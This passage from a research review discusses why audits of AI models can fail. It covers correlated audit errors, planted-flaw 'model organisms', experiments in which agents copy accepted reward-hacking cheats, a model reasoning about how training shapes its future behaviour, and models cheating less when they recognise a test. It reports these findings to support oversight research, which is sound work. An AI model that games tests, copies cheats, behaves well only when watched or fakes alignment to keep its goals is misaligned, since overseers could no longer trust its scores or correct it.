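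Combining the results of several audits can go wrong even when each result is correct. Suppose three audits each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if they share an assumption that is false 5% of the time, and all three miss the model whenever it is false, they all miss it at least 5% of the time. Research by copies of one model is likely to have more of these shared errors than research by different people.

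People make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. This resembles selection bias, except that it favors persuasive reports rather than lucky scores. Reading more reports does not remove this bias, because the same training shaped all of them. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, or produce arguments that people cannot follow.

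Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their problem is easier because they use benchmarks fixed in advance to decide whether a method works, so nobody has to judge an agent's reasoning. That is a good answer for their claim that a method reduces a failure they can measure. It doesn't extend to the claim that a model is safe, because somebody still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover the failures that matter. They accept that their tests are only proxies, that rare or new failures may have no benchmark, and that they have not checked whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

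Agents might eventually write the missing benchmarks, but so far they need help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent at Meta build tests of research ability and keep the hardest valid version from ten rounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a test the agent built alone, and 65.9 on a different test for which people gave the agent detailed directions and source material. Keeping the hardest version can select a test that is broken, or one that happens to be hard only for the models used to measure difficulty. The team therefore had judges check each version and tried it on a model outside the loop. On the test with detailed directions, that model scored 39.1, lower than the two models inside the loop, so the test was not hard only for those two.

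### Models with a deliberate flaw

A team can test whether an audit would catch a dangerous winner by training a model to have a particular flaw, such as lying about its work, and seeing whether the audit finds it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed to study a disease. Bowkis and colleagues list them among the substitutes for watching a dangerous model in real use.

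The argument for planting flaws in some models is that researchers then know what an audit should find. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit is weak. Suppose an audit catches 70% of models with a planted flaw and never raises a false alarm. If 10% of candidate models have the flaw, about 3% of those that pass still have it. Nobody could estimate the 70% without planting flaws. Planting them also lets researchers study failures that are too rare to study in ordinary models.

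The team has made a harmful model on purpose. If someone gives it real tools, or its weights leak, the failures it was built to show could happen outside the experiment. The usual precautions are to use small models, keep the weights private, and withhold access to real systems. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training tasks avoided real systems by having another language model simulate the results of every action.

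These limits also reduce what the experiment can show. A small model may not be capable of the deception that people worry about in a large one, and a planted flaw may be easier to find or remove than one that arose in ordinary training. Different flaws can also be hard to tell apart. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the testing organization Apollo Research suggests that current models mostly pursue rewards and good grades rather than hidden long-term plans, based partly on Apollo's own model organisms. But a model with such a plan could behave exactly the same way on a test.

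### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculations about the best of 150 models assume that luck affects each model independently, but bad behaviour may not arise independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at specific tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

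Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. With no examples to follow, 44% of single agents cheated when one sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 6% of team agents who were not told this.

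Some agents still cheated after seeing cheats that had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the cheat was recorded as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

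Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents with a single planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

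Vaid used one OpenAI model for most of the experiments, planted the first cheat in most of them, and tested only programming problems with a faulty test. Results also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

When cheating spreads between trial learners, a search that trains many of them yields less information than the same number of independent runs would. If 150 agents work in 30 separate teams of five, and each has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, about 30% of the teams will contain at least one cheater. In the next round, nearly everyone in those teams may cheat. The 150 agents then give little more information than 30 independent agents would, and an inspector who looks at a few teams could easily miss the problem or think it is universal.

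Chen and colleagues' agents shared code and scores on a forum much like Vaid's record. The monitor checked for cheating only after each run, so a cheat could have influenced the other agents during the run. Closing the forum would prevent this, but when the team removed it in a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The forum could then stay open, and code that failed would not get the approval that leads agents to copy it.

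### Models that reason about their own training

Trial runs can also affect later models if a model takes its own training into account. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, occasionally reasoned about whether training would reinforce what it was about to do. It sometimes decided against a bad action because taking it might make a later model more likely to repeat it. This reasoning appeared in records of ordinary tests at Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted it, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

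In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way. It could behave well during training to keep its goals from being changed, then act on them afterwards. A search that keeps the best-behaved trial learners would keep this model too.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning, so they want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to leave an output out of training or give it a negative reward. In other work, OpenAI found that by the end of one reinforcement learning run, the model's reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers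 had trouble telling whether it thought it was being tested.

The remedies for selection bias fail when a model behaves differently under test, much as they fail when the simulator has an error. New questions and new random seeds give the same flattering result, because the model is still being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one test environment, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

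Suppose a company is choosing between two models. One cheats 10% of the time in every setting, and the other cheats 7% of the time in tests it can recognize and 34% of the time otherwise. If the company relied on scores from recognizable tests, it would choose the second. The more models it compared, the more likely it would be to find one that cheats less in recognizable tests than elsewhere.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct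 the audit scores for this effect.
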